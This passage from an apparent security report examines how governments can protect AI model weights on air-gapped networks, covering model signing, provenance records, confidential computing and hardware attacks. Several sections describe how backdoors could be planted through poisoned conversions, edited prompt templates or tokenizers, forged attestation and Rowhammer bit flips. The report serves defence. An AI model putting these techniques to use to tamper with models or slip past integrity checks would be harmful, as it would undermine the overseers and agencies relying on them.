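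The incident also exposed a weakness in a kind of staging software often used to supply isolated networks. OpenAI said its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that fetches software packages from the internet and keeps copies for internal use. The maker, JFrog, has released a fix, and Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counted eight flaws credited to OpenAI in the notes for the new version. Agencies therefore also have to patch the staging systems they use to check updates.

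Former officials and security experts expect similar trouble in government. In *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026), they say that ageing systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could open paths into federal networks.

### Patching late or patching often

Operators of internet-connected systems are usually advised to install security fixes as fast as possible. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws first, warning that AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks on those who haven't installed it. Agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, according to ExecutiveGov. After the Hugging Face breach, Pete Waterman, the head of FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, said that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly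 should not be allowed to sell to agencies, as reported in Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026).

CISA has no authority over national security systems, so its deadlines don't bind classified networks. Many of them would struggle to meet a three-day deadline. Moving quickly also adds a risk there that it doesn't add elsewhere, because each delivery is another chance to bring in a compromised component, and deliveries are one of the few ways into an isolated network.

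As an example with invented figures, suppose that checking and transferring a delivery takes two weeks, and that one delivery in 1,000 contains something malicious that every check misses.

| Deliveries | Average wait for a fix | Chance of at least one bad delivery in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 18 days | 23% |
| Monthly | 29 days | 6% |
| Quarterly | 60 days | 2% |
| Yearly | 197 days | 0.5% |

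The last column makes rare deliveries look safer than they are, because a yearly delivery contains a year of changed code and is more likely to include something harmful than a weekly one. Infrequent updates also don't protect against a patient attacker. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds network-management software. The updates went out from March, and nobody raised the alarm until December, so a customer who updated every three months would have installed the backdoor and kept it for half a year or more.

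Holding new releases in staging helps against cruder attacks. People exposed both the fake OpenAI model and the Ultralytics malware within days, so an agency that waited two weeks would have heard about either one before importing it.

How urgent a fix is depends on who can reach the flaw. If an attacker would need to connect from the internet, the air gap already blocks the attack and the fix can wait for the next routine delivery. If an ordinary user or a hostile document could exploit the flaw, the air gap gives little protection and the fix is urgent. Flaws in serving software and in programs that open documents are often urgent for this reason. CISA's order similarly ranks flaws partly by how exposed the affected system is. AI makes quick fixes more important because, as Epoch AI's Firefox test showed, it can cheaply turn a published fix into a working attack.

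Faster transfers would ease the trade-off, and several companies sell products that provide them. Everfox's *Accelerating Software Adoption through Secure Pathways* (2025) describes a joint product with Palantir that automates the delivery of software and AI to classified and air-gapped networks. Automation spares administrators hours of copying files, applies the same rules every time, and can reduce how long a fix waits for someone to carry it. But it doesn't make the contents easier to judge, and it would deliver a compromised update just as quickly.

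### What Stuxnet did without a network connection

The best-documented case of malware crossing an air gap is Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. The computers that controlled the centrifuges had no internet connection. News reports have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. According to a 2011 analysis by the security company Symantec, the attackers first infected five organisations in Iran, which Kaspersky researchers later identified as industrial suppliers and contractors. Stuxnet then spread on USB drives and in the files that engineers used to program industrial equipment.

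The checks in a modern inbound process would have struggled to catch Stuxnet. It used four flaws that Microsoft didn't know about, so no fixes existed. Some of its files carried valid digital signatures, made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. It also used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in October 2008, so prompt patching would have closed only one of its routes.

Once inside the isolated network, Stuxnet needed no outside instructions. It acted only where it found a particular arrangement of equipment, much as a backdoored model might misbehave only when processing reports about one company. It changed the speed of centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings it had recorded earlier. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

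Stuxnet's makers designed it to spread between computers so that it could reach Natanz, and it eventually infected about 100,000 machines around the world. A small Belarusian security company discovered it in June 2010 while investigating why a customer's computer kept restarting. A saboteur who altered only the government's copy of a model would avoid this risk of discovery, because the government itself would take the model to the isolated network and no altered copies would spread to outside computers.

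## Checking where weights came from and that they are unchanged

An agency checks that a model is unchanged by comparing the hashes of its files (short fingerprints computed from their contents) with those of the approved copy. Someone able to swap the model on a hub or a courier's drive can usually swap the hashes too. Model signing addresses this by adding a digital signature to the list of hashes. Only the holder of a secret key can produce that signature.

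### How model signing works

The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that treats all of a model's files as one unit. The process has five steps:

1. The developer computes a hash of every file. A common type, SHA-256, is 256 bits long whatever the size of the file.
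2. A program lists the file names and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but can't make a new one.
4. The manifest and signature travel with the model in a small separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
5. Before loading the model, the recipient checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

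The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends the same format. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains that if each file were signed separately, recipients would have to collect and check many signatures, and the files could get out of sync. A single manifest also prevents an attacker from combining new weights with an old tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces for the model), a mix in which every separate signature would still be valid.

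### Three files and one altered bit

A toy model has three files, each containing one letter. The table gives the first eight of the 64 characters in each file's SHA-256 hash, before and after someone alters the weights.

| File | Original contents | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | b | 3e23e816 | 2e7d2c03 |
| Tokenizer | a | ca978112 | ca978112 |
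| Configuration | d | 18ac3e73 | 18ac3e73 |

Computers store "b" as 01100010. Flipping the last bit gives 01100011, which is "c", and the new hash looks nothing like the old one. The same would happen if one bit changed in a terabyte of weights. The hash doesn't show what the change does, so it can't be used to tell sabotage from damage caused by a faulty drive.

An attacker who changes the weights could put the new hash in the manifest, but then the developer's signature would no longer match. They could sign the new manifest with their own key, but that key wouldn't be on the agency's list of trusted keys. They therefore have to obtain the developer's signing key, add their own key to the list, or tamper with the checking program.

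An administrator of the classified system may well be able to change the key list or the checking program. The check protects much better against insiders if the people who can write to the weights can't change either one.

### Files besides the weights

Several smaller files also affect a model's answers. Suppose, as before, that an attacker wants an intelligence agency's summariser to leave out one shipping company.

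| File | What it normally does | What a hostile edit could do |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbers for the model | Delete the company's name before the model reads it |
| Prompt template | Wraps each request in standard text | Add an instruction to ignore the company |
| Adapter | Adjusts the model with a few extra weights | Teach it to omit the company |
| Configuration | Sets options such as the maximum input length | Cut off the end of long batches of reports |

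An attacker can edit a template without training the model or changing its weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that people commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and keep changing templates afterwards. The paper's attack works in that setting but fails if the defender signs the whole release and checks it when the model runs. The paper also reports that open model hubs rarely sign whole releases.

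Under OMS, a developer can sign every file in the release, but not the adapters and standing instructions that an agency adds later. The agency therefore needs its own signed manifest of everything the running system loads. The checking program must also reject any file the manifest doesn't list, or someone could add an adapter to the folder without failing the check.

### Checking before every load

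CoSAI recommends checking a model straight after download and again just before loading it into memory. The second check matters more for insider threats, because the files may sit for months on disks that administrators can write to.

Repeated checks take time. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) measured how much time they added for a set of files totalling 140 gigabytes, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights. Hashing the files as they downloaded added less than 0.1%, while reading them again afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes. At that speed a terabyte would take well over two hours, though the test used a fairly slow cloud disk and a fast drive would take minutes. Operators who want the system running again after a restart will still be tempted to skip the check.

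Kliukovkin contributes to KServe, an open-source platform for running models, and has proposed building signature checks into it. He argues that a model should not start if its signature is missing or the checking program crashes, because an attacker who controls the storage can easily delete a signature. This rule lets a saboteur shut the system down by deleting one small file, a risk he accepts. A military command might not accept that risk during a crisis, so it would want a second verified copy of the model stored under someone else's control.

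An attacker could also substitute an older version of the model with known weaknesses, since the developer's signature on it is still valid. Requiring the files to match the hash of the approved version prevents this. However, the check covers only the files on disk, and proving what the machine loaded requires hardware attestation.

### Verification without a network

An isolated computer can check a signature because it needs only the files, the signature and the right public key. It is harder to know whether the key can still be trusted.

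The agency has to install the key before the model arrives, because someone who tampers with a drive carrying both can replace both. Red Hat's *Verifying signed artifacts in an offline environment* tells users to carry in an archive of trusted keys along with a file containing the archive's hash. The hash detects accidental damage, but someone who replaced the archive could replace the hash too. The agency could avoid this problem by collecting the key from the vendor in person, perhaps when it signs the contract.

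Keys also get stolen. If a developer revokes a stolen key in March, telling everyone to stop trusting it, an agency whose revocation list dates from February would still accept a model that the thief signed in April. GitHub warns that offline users of its signing system won't know about revocations made since they last exported its trusted keys. It advises exporting the keys again whenever new signed material is brought into the offline environment. The agency should then recheck the models it already has, since one of them may depend on a revoked key.

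Many developers avoid long-lived keys by using Sigstore, a free signing service. The developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes and records the signing in a public log. According to *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), Sigstore's guide to the main OMS tool, nobody can remove an entry from this log undetected, so developers can watch it for signatures they didn't make.

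An isolated computer can't consult the log, but it can check a stored proof that the log contains the entry. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until one hash remains, which the log's operator signs. Proving that an entry belongs to the log takes one neighbouring hash from each level. For a billion entries, that is about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte, and the proof fits in the signature file.

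Kliukovkin writes that air-gapped systems have to use ordinary keys or certificates because Sigstore's method requires access to its public services. This seems too strict for checking signatures. In *Pre-PEP discussion*, a Python forum thread, a developer of Sigstore's Python software explains that the software makes no online log lookups by default when the signature bundle includes the log proof. GitHub's offline procedure also uses stored material. Ordinary keys are still simpler to manage on an isolated network, but using them doesn't automatically leave a public record.

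A stored proof shows that somebody made the signature and the log recorded it, but it can't show later events, such as the developer reporting the signature as a forgery the next day. GitHub's offline check also can't detect whether a different owner has since taken over a project's name, so GitHub recommends comparing the project's permanent ID number. This would help against the kind of name takeover that researchers demonstrated on Hugging Face.

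### When the agency changes the model

Fine-tuning a model or converting it to lower precision produces new weight files, so the vendor's manifest no longer matches them. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every such change requires new hashes and a new signature.

The agency can repair the chain by recording how each version of the model was made from the previous one. Suppose an integrator receives model A, checks the vendor's signature and converts it into model B. The integrator signs a manifest for B that includes A's hash and describes the conversion. If the agency then fine-tunes B into C, it signs a manifest for C that includes the hashes of B and the training data. The serving software only has to check C, but an investigator can follow the records back to A.

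Some fine-tuning methods put all the changes in an adapter. This leaves the vendor's files and signature intact, and the agency needs to sign only the adapter and a manifest for the combined system.

In these records, the integrator's signature on B doesn't prove that B came from A. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest converter can validly sign a backdoored model. They propose that somebody else repeat the conversion and check that the hashes match.

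One study examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of models converted to the GGUF format. None recorded enough to repeat the conversion under the study's rules, although the original weights and any calibration data seemed to be available for as many as 148. All 198 lacked a record of how the conversion software was built.

This matters because some compilers, the programs that turn source code into runnable software, merge a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice. The tiny difference can change the values stored in the converted model. When Liu and Tsai turned this merging off, two quite different computers produced identical files for all four conversion types in their main test, with no meaningful loss of quality.

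They also tried to reproduce eight published files from four repositories. They matched one using only what the publisher had disclosed. After adding the compiler setting and the exact precision used for each part of the model, they matched seven on one type of processor. They had to use the publisher's calibration file, which records which weights matter most, because recomputing it gave slightly different numbers and changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights.

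Checking is easier for an agency that converts its own models, because it can keep all of these records and have two engineers do the conversion separately on identical machines. If the hashes match, neither engineer has secretly altered the result, unless they worked together or used the same compromised software. This is a strong defence against the rounding attack described earlier, in which the person doing the conversion plants the backdoor. It doesn't protect against original weights that someone has prepared to misbehave after conversion, because both engineers would produce the same bad model.

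If the two results differ, the agency could try to judge whether the differences look innocent, but Liu and Tsai show why this is risky. In a model with about 1.1 billion converted weights, an attacker could hide roughly two million small, randomly placed edits among differences that could arise without tampering. By making small, carefully chosen changes to the numbers for a single word, Liu and Tsai also made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistical tests detected the change. A similar attempt on an arithmetic question failed, so the attack isn't fully reliable.

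Fine-tuning is harder to repeat exactly. Training spreads calculations across many chips, and small differences in the order of those calculations usually change the final weights. A second engineer who repeated the training would probably get a model that behaves similarly but has different hashes, so the agency has to rely more on its records of who trained the model and on what data.

### Build records and bills of materials

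A model can come with a build attestation, which is a signed statement of how a file was produced, and a bill of materials, which lists what went into the file.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a build attestation should contain and how well the builder should protect the build process. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the attestation identifies the builder and records the build instructions, the settings and the hashes of the inputs. Like OMS manifests, the attestation uses in-toto, a standard format for signed statements about steps in a supply chain. The latest version, SLSA 1.2, adds requirements for protecting source code before the build.

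These records were designed for software, and some details that matter for models are optional. Liu and Tsai found that SLSA can record calibration data and compiler settings, but none of the standards they examined requires both in a form that would let someone else repeat a conversion. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) adds that SLSA doesn't cover how a finished file gets from the builder to the user. For an isolated network, that transfer includes the download, the staging area and the courier, so the agency has to keep its own records of it.

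A bill of materials for an AI system might list the base model, training datasets and software libraries. The main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, and both have versions for AI. NCSC New Zealand and its partners recommend that organisations require a bill for AI systems. Bills are most useful when a component turns out to be bad. When LAION-5B, an image collection that contained child abuse material, was withdrawn, an agency with complete bills could have searched them for every affected model without connecting to an outside network.

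Few public models come with enough information for such a search. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the labels on 1.9 million Hugging Face models and found that 29.6% listed a base model and only 7.1% listed any training datasets. Many of these models are probably hobby projects that no government would consider, so the figures may understate what serious suppliers provide. A government can demand more information in a contract, but it can't easily tell whether the supplier has left something out.

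### Testing a claimed ancestry

When records are missing or doubtful, researchers can examine a model to try to identify which models it was derived from. A fine-tuned model usually resembles the original in many ways, both in its weights and in its answers.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models. The test calculates how likely the similarities between two models would be if they had started from separate random weights. It correctly identified every related pair. The basic version assumes nobody has tried to disguise the relationship, for example by reordering the model's internal parts. A second version resists such tricks but no longer gives an exact probability of a false alarm.

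*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test of whether one model was derived from another that uses only the models' answers. On over 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, the test was right 90% to 95% of the time when it reported that one model came from another, and it found 80% to 90% of the true descendants. These models were much smaller than those on classified networks, and a larger share of the test's positive results would be wrong if few of the models tested were related.

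These tests could expose a supplier that claims to have trained a model from scratch but built it on a model from a prohibited country. They are of little use against sabotage, because a backdoored copy of an approved model is still derived from that model and should pass.

### Who signs and who checks in 2026

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. A customer who checks the signature on Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, learns that NVIDIA published those files but still has to trust that NVIDIA received the right ones from Meta. Customers who follow NVIDIA's instructions also download the model, signature and certificate all from NVIDIA's own service, so a cautious agency would confirm the certificate by another route.

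IBM signs its Granite language models, though *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls signing "an experimental feature". IBM used Sigstore for version 4.2 and earlier, and moved to certificates with version 5.0. Certificates suit isolated networks because administrators can install the root certificate in advance. Red Hat also publishes instructions for checking its signature on a packaged Granite model.

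Google's model hub, Kaggle, worked with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) on signing models automatically at upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes this as integrated into Kaggle in one place but calls it an experiment and a prototype elsewhere, so it isn't good evidence that Kaggle routinely signs its models.

Signature checking lags behind signing. In July 2026 Kliukovkin reported that enforcing signatures when a serving system downloads a model was still manual. His own proposal for KServe was under review. Red Hat sells a tool that can check a model before the serving software starts, but operators have to mark which systems it should cover, and it checks files already on disk without controlling the download. The main OMS tool was still labelled an "alpha" release in October 2025.

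The Pentagon's Iron Bank repository signs the software containers it approves. The signature protects a model packed inside the container but not weights that the container loads from elsewhere. RAND recommends checking model weights with hashes and digital signatures, and NCSC New Zealand and its partners give similar advice, but these recommendations don't show whether classified networks use such checks. The confirmed examples of signing are all models that customers can download, so they don't show whether OpenAI signed the o3 files it delivered to Los Alamos in briefcases, or whether the laboratory checked them before loading.

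### When the signer is dishonest

A valid signature shows who approved the weights, not that they are safe. If the weights already contained a backdoor when they were signed, whether the developer planted it or it came from poisoned training data, they will still pass every check. Only testing the model's behaviour might reveal the backdoor.

An honest developer can also sign a model after someone has tampered with it. The malicious SolarWinds updates carried genuine signatures because the intruders altered the software before the company signed it. Signing a model just before publication, as NVIDIA does, leaves a similar gap. CoSAI warns that a malicious insider could change a model between the end of training and its release, and recommends signing at both points. The two sets of hashes should match unless the developer makes legitimate changes in between, in which case it needs a signed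 record of each change.

An insider who controls the signing key can sign anything. Keeping the key in a hardware device, which the OMS tool supports, stops the insider from copying it, but they can still use it at work unless the device requires a second person's approval. A public log of signatures makes unauthorised ones easier to discover if the developer monitors it. Developers of secret government models may not want their releases in a public log, so they would need a private one that the insider can't edit.

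Signing by a hub creates a different risk. Under Kaggle's prototype, the hub confirms the uploader's identity and requests the signature, so an intruder with full control of such a hub might be able to sign altered models in other people's names. The log would record the forgeries, but an isolated agency would learn of them only when somebody outside noticed and the news reached it. If the original developer instead signs a model before uploading it, an intruder who controls the hub can't produce a valid signature for an altered version. An agency importing models after the July break-in at Hugging Face could have used such developer signatures to check that nobody had altered the models.

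Signed records can help investigators trace a backdoor even when a dishonest signer planted it. If an agency discovers a backdoor in its summariser and the files match the vendor's manifest, investigators can rule out tampering after the vendor signed them and concentrate on the vendor's staff, training data and build systems. If the files match only the integrator's manifest, the agency can repeat the integrator's conversion from the vendor's original and check whether the result matches.

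## Protecting weights while the model is running

Encrypting and signing model files protects them on a drive, but a system has to decrypt the weights to use them. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a large language model. An administrator or maintenance engineer may therefore be able to read the weights while the model runs, or change them after the signature check.

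### Where the readable copy is

When an ordinary AI server starts a model, its main processor reads the encrypted files from a drive, decrypts them into main memory and sends the weights to the accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculations. A large model needs several accelerators, which exchange data over fast links. The decrypted weights stay in the accelerators' memory until someone stops the model, perhaps weeks later.

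An administrator could inspect the server's memory or change the serving software to save a decrypted copy of the weights. A maintenance engineer could open the case and attach equipment to the connections between chips.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to prevent a machine's administrator from inspecting a program running on it. The processor sets aside an area of memory called a trusted execution environment (TEE) and encrypts its contents with a key that stays inside the chip. AI systems often run a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) inside the TEE. The administrator can still start or stop the virtual machine, but anyone who reads its memory from outside gets only encrypted data. With NVIDIA's recent accelerators, the protection extends to the chips that hold the weights.

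To protect a model this way, the developer and customer go through six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers them without the key.
2. The customer starts a protected virtual machine. The processor computes hashes of the firmware and software it loads, and the accelerator does the same for its own firmware.
3. A separate computer, the verifier, sends a random number. The processor and accelerator each put this number and their hashes in a report and sign it with a key that depends on a secret built into the chip. This is attestation. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report.
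4. The verifier checks the signatures against the chipmakers' certificates and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.
5. If everything matches, a key server sends the decryption key in a form that only this virtual machine can read.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the accelerator over an encrypted connection.

If an administrator alters the serving software to save a copy of the weights, the software's hash changes, the report no longer matches the approved list, and the key server withholds the decryption key. The administrator could write a false report containing the old hash but couldn't sign it without the chip's signing key, so the scheme depends on that signing key staying secret.

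Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between keeping users' data confidential and keeping the model confidential. A government cares mostly about its data and the developer about its model, but the same technique can protect both. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a setup designed to protect both the model's weights and the confidential test questions.

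Attestation shows which software started, but not whether it is safe. If the approved serving software has a flaw like the ones Oligo found, an attacker who exploits it will be inside the protected area with the decrypted weights. NVIDIA's system for protecting the accelerator also has gaps. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of the system, found that it encrypts the contents of messages between the driver and the accelerator but leaves some information about the message queues readable. The study calls the system a major step forward but says its proprietary parts make it hard for outsiders to analyse.

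According to VentureBeat, 84% of respondents to a survey by an industry group and the research firm IDC had difficulty validating attestation reports. An organisation that releases the key without properly checking the report gets little protection from the other steps.

### Who holds the key behind an air gap

In a public cloud, the developer can run the verifier and key server itself, or ask an independent party to check the reports. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes a Google Cloud service in which Intel can verify a protected environment before the customer's keys are released. An isolated machine can't contact Intel or the developer, so someone inside the air gap has to check its report.

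The verifier needs only small files, such as the chipmakers' certificates, the approved hashes and a list of revoked keys. Couriers can bring these in, but the revocation list will always be somewhat out of date, as with model signatures.

Deciding who should run the verifier is harder. If the agency's administrators run both it and the key server, they can approve altered software or take the key. The arrangement would still protect the weights from the people who manage the AI servers, provided they are different people. If the developer's cleared employees run the verifier instead, the developer keeps control of its model, but it could also refuse to release the key after a restart, which a military command would probably object to. The two sides could each hold half the key, but if the server restarted at night, the model would stay offline until both key holders could be reached.

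Google has more control over Gemini's weights when the model runs on a customer's premises with an internet connection than when it is air-gapped. For the connected version, Google Cloud requires constant contact with its attestation service. If the connection drops for more than 30 minutes, the protected virtual machines shut down until it returns. The air-gapped version can't maintain that contact, and Google says it cannot shut that version down remotely, according to DataCentreNews UK. Any system that releases keys for the air-gapped version therefore has to be on the customer's side of the gap. It is not publicly clear who operates such a system or what it checks.

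### Gemini on isolated hardware

Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) is probably the best-documented way to run a leading closed model on isolated hardware. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes an air-gapped version that runs on hardware Google supplies and a connected version that runs on the customer's own. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced in April 2025 that the US government had authorised the air-gapped version for Secret and Top Secret missions. Gemini became generally available on it in August 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that customers could run Gemini 3.5 Flash on it by the end of October 2026.

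The authorisations don't cover every GDC product. Google Cloud says a smaller, three-machine air-gapped appliance is accredited only for unclassified data (IL5). Like the impact levels, an authorisation to hold government secrets doesn't measure how well the system protects Gemini's weights.

Most public information about how GDC protects weights comes from companies that sell it. NVIDIA says its confidential computing secures sensitive code in the Gemini models and lets model owners protect against unauthorised access or tampering. Buck, in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*, says that even the people operating the infrastructure can't see or alter a customer's prompts and fine-tuning data, but this promise doesn't cover Google's own secrets, such as the weights. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says that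 protected virtual machines and Intel attestation guard model weights in use, but it describes the connected version of GDC, not the air-gapped one. None of these statements comes with results from an independent attack on the product or shows which protections a classified customer has switched on.

Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* tells customers to carry the software in on a portable drive and check it with either a SHA-256 or an MD5 hash. MD5 is much weaker, because someone who prepares the files can construct two different versions with the same hash.

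### What disappears when the power goes off

Cirrascale, a cloud company, sells Gemini on a single Dell server with eight NVIDIA accelerators. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said the model exists only in volatile memory, so "as soon as the power is off, the model is gone." He also said that if someone tampers with the protections, the machine shuts down, records the violation, and then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

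The claim about power leaves open where an isolated server gets the weights when the electricity comes back. If its drives hold no copy, every power cut would require a private connection to Google or a replacement server, the two methods Driggers gave for installing a new version. It seems more likely that the drives hold an encrypted copy and that only the readable weights and the key disappear. The connected version runs on a very similar Dell server, and Google Cloud's specification for it includes six drives of about 15 terabytes each for the protected virtual machines' data.

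If that is right, cutting the power protects the weights from someone who steals the server without the key, but not from an insider who acts while the server is running. Cirrascale also advertises a fully air-gapped version on its product page, but doesn't repeat the claim about power there.

VentureBeat adds that nobody, including the customer, can extract or inspect the weights. This protects Google's weights from the customer, but it also means an agency cannot hash the weights itself or search them for a backdoor. The agency has to rely on Google's signatures and attestation reports, and on what it can learn by prompting the model.

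### Attacks on protected memory

In 2025 researchers published two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, on the protected memory of widely used server processors. Both use an interposer, a small piece of hardware fitted between a memory module and its slot (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). With TEE.fail, an attacker records the encrypted data passing through the slot and infers secrets from patterns in it. Battering RAM makes several memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data by an unprotected route.

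Both attacks work because the processors encrypt memory deterministically, which means the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An attacker who records the same encrypted value twice at one address knows that the data there was the same both times, even without decrypting it. Enough of these observations, made while the processor is using a secret key, can reveal the key.

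Chipmakers could prevent this by making the encryption vary with every write. Intel once sold consumer processors that did so, but discontinued the feature partly because it hurt performance. A software update can't fix existing chips, and *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic as of 2026.

According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail can extract the complete key used to certify attestation reports on Intel's current system. With that key, an attacker can sign a report that makes an ordinary computer appear to be a protected machine running approved software. A verifier that accepts the report will release the decryption key for the weights, so the attacker doesn't need to copy a terabyte of weights through the interposer. The news article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes TEE.fail as cheap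 and simple, and reports that it defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA.

Some attacks need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* presents one against AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The attack extracts the secret from which each chip derives its attestation keys for different firmware versions. Someone with this secret could make a chip with old, vulnerable firmware appear fully updated. Milan dates from 2021, so a government buying new hardware would get a later design, but isolated systems often stay in service for years.

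### The insider in the room

Chipmakers generally exclude physical attacks from their threat model, the list of attacks a product is designed to resist. Thiergart and colleagues note the same exclusion for commercial AI accelerators. This exclusion is reasonable in a public cloud, where customers worry mainly about remote hackers and other customers, and the cloud company's guards keep strangers away from the racks.

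Guards at a classified site let maintenance engineers in. An engineer replaces faulty memory by switching off a server, opening it and removing a memory module, and fitting an interposer takes the same steps. The chipmakers' promises therefore don't cover one of the insiders a government most needs to worry about. VentureBeat reported that even physical possession of the Gemini server gives no access to the weights, which is more than the chipmakers promise.

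Before the server arrives, someone at a warehouse or repair depot could also extract its attestation key, remove the interposer and send the machine on with no visible sign of tampering. The stolen key would remain useful until the manufacturer revoked it and the revocation reached the isolated verifier.

A verifier can limit the damage by accepting reports only from machines that the agency has registered, rather than from any machine with a genuine Intel or AMD chip. It would then reject reports signed with a key extracted from an unregistered second-hand server. *TEE Anchor* proposes a related system in which an organisation vouches for its own machines, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses how to establish which data centre a protected machine is in. Neither idea stops an engineer from attacking a registered machine, so the site also needs seals on the cases, records of every memory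 module and a competent person watching any repair.

Confidential computing is still worth having. An administrator who might otherwise copy the weights by typing a few commands would, unless the software has a flaw, have to open the server and use specialised equipment without anyone noticing. The developer should therefore still control who can open the server.

### Flipping bits after the check

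An insider could sabotage a model by changing its weights after they have loaded. One way is Rowhammer, which exploits how closely memory chips pack their cells. Repeatedly reading one row of cells can disturb the neighbouring rows and flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back.

*GPUHammer* (2025) presents the first such attack on NVIDIA graphics processors with GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. The researchers flipped bits in the weights of AI models, which in the worst case reduced accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%.

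One bit can do this much harm because of how computers store numbers. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent (the scale of the number) and ten for the digits. Suppose a weight is 0.5:

| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Last digit bit | About 0.5005 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

The first change would normally make no difference, but the last makes the weight 65,536 times larger, which can swamp everything else the network calculates.

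A hash check at start-up does not detect a bit flipped in the accelerator's memory, because it reads the files on the drive. Those files still match the signed list after the flip. Restarting the model reloads the correct weights and removes the evidence. An attestation report based on start-up hashes does not show the change either.

Operators could check the weights again in memory while the model runs. VentureBeat reports that a current NVIDIA accelerator has a memory speed of about 8 terabytes a second, so reading 140 gigabytes of weights would take roughly a fiftieth of a second. Computing the hash would take longer, but an hourly check seems practical. Operators could also ask the model the same questions every hour and compare the answers. This would quickly expose a collapse in accuracy, but probably not a small change that affects reports about one shipping company.

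For now, bit flips are a less practical threat to a classified model than an administrator with write access. The attacker has to run a program on the same accelerator, which few people can do if the machine serves only one model. The attack is easier on a shared supercomputer where scientists run their own code. The *GPUHammer* experiments also used a workstation card, the A6000, while the servers in Google's product use accelerators with a different type of memory.

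Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair errors, used to be an adequate defence against attacks that flip bits in memory. *GPUThor* (2026) reports that four earlier attacks on graphics processors flipped only tens of bits in each memory bank, few enough for error correction to handle. *GPUThor* uses less regular memory access patterns to attack processors with error correction switched on.

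One of the four earlier attacks, GPUBreach, matters more for theft. It altered the tables that control which parts of memory a program may use, then gained control of the whole system. A scientist with permission to run programs on a shared machine might therefore gain an administrator's access to the weights without being an administrator.

### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the server, taps the connections between chips or physically attacks the hardware. The table lists their main requirements and the shortcomings they identify in current products.

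| Requirement | Attack it is meant to stop | Shortcoming identified |
|---|---|---|
| A built-in identity and a key store that the server can't read | Impersonating an accelerator or stealing its keys | None specified |
| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | Reading weights through the server | NVIDIA Blackwell relies on the main processor's TEE |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Tapping the connections | None specified |
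| Running only signed code | Loading software that copies weights | Blackwell relies on the main processor's TEE; current products don't block harmful combinations of approved operations |
| Tamper protection for computing cores and memory | Opening or probing the hardware | Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks |

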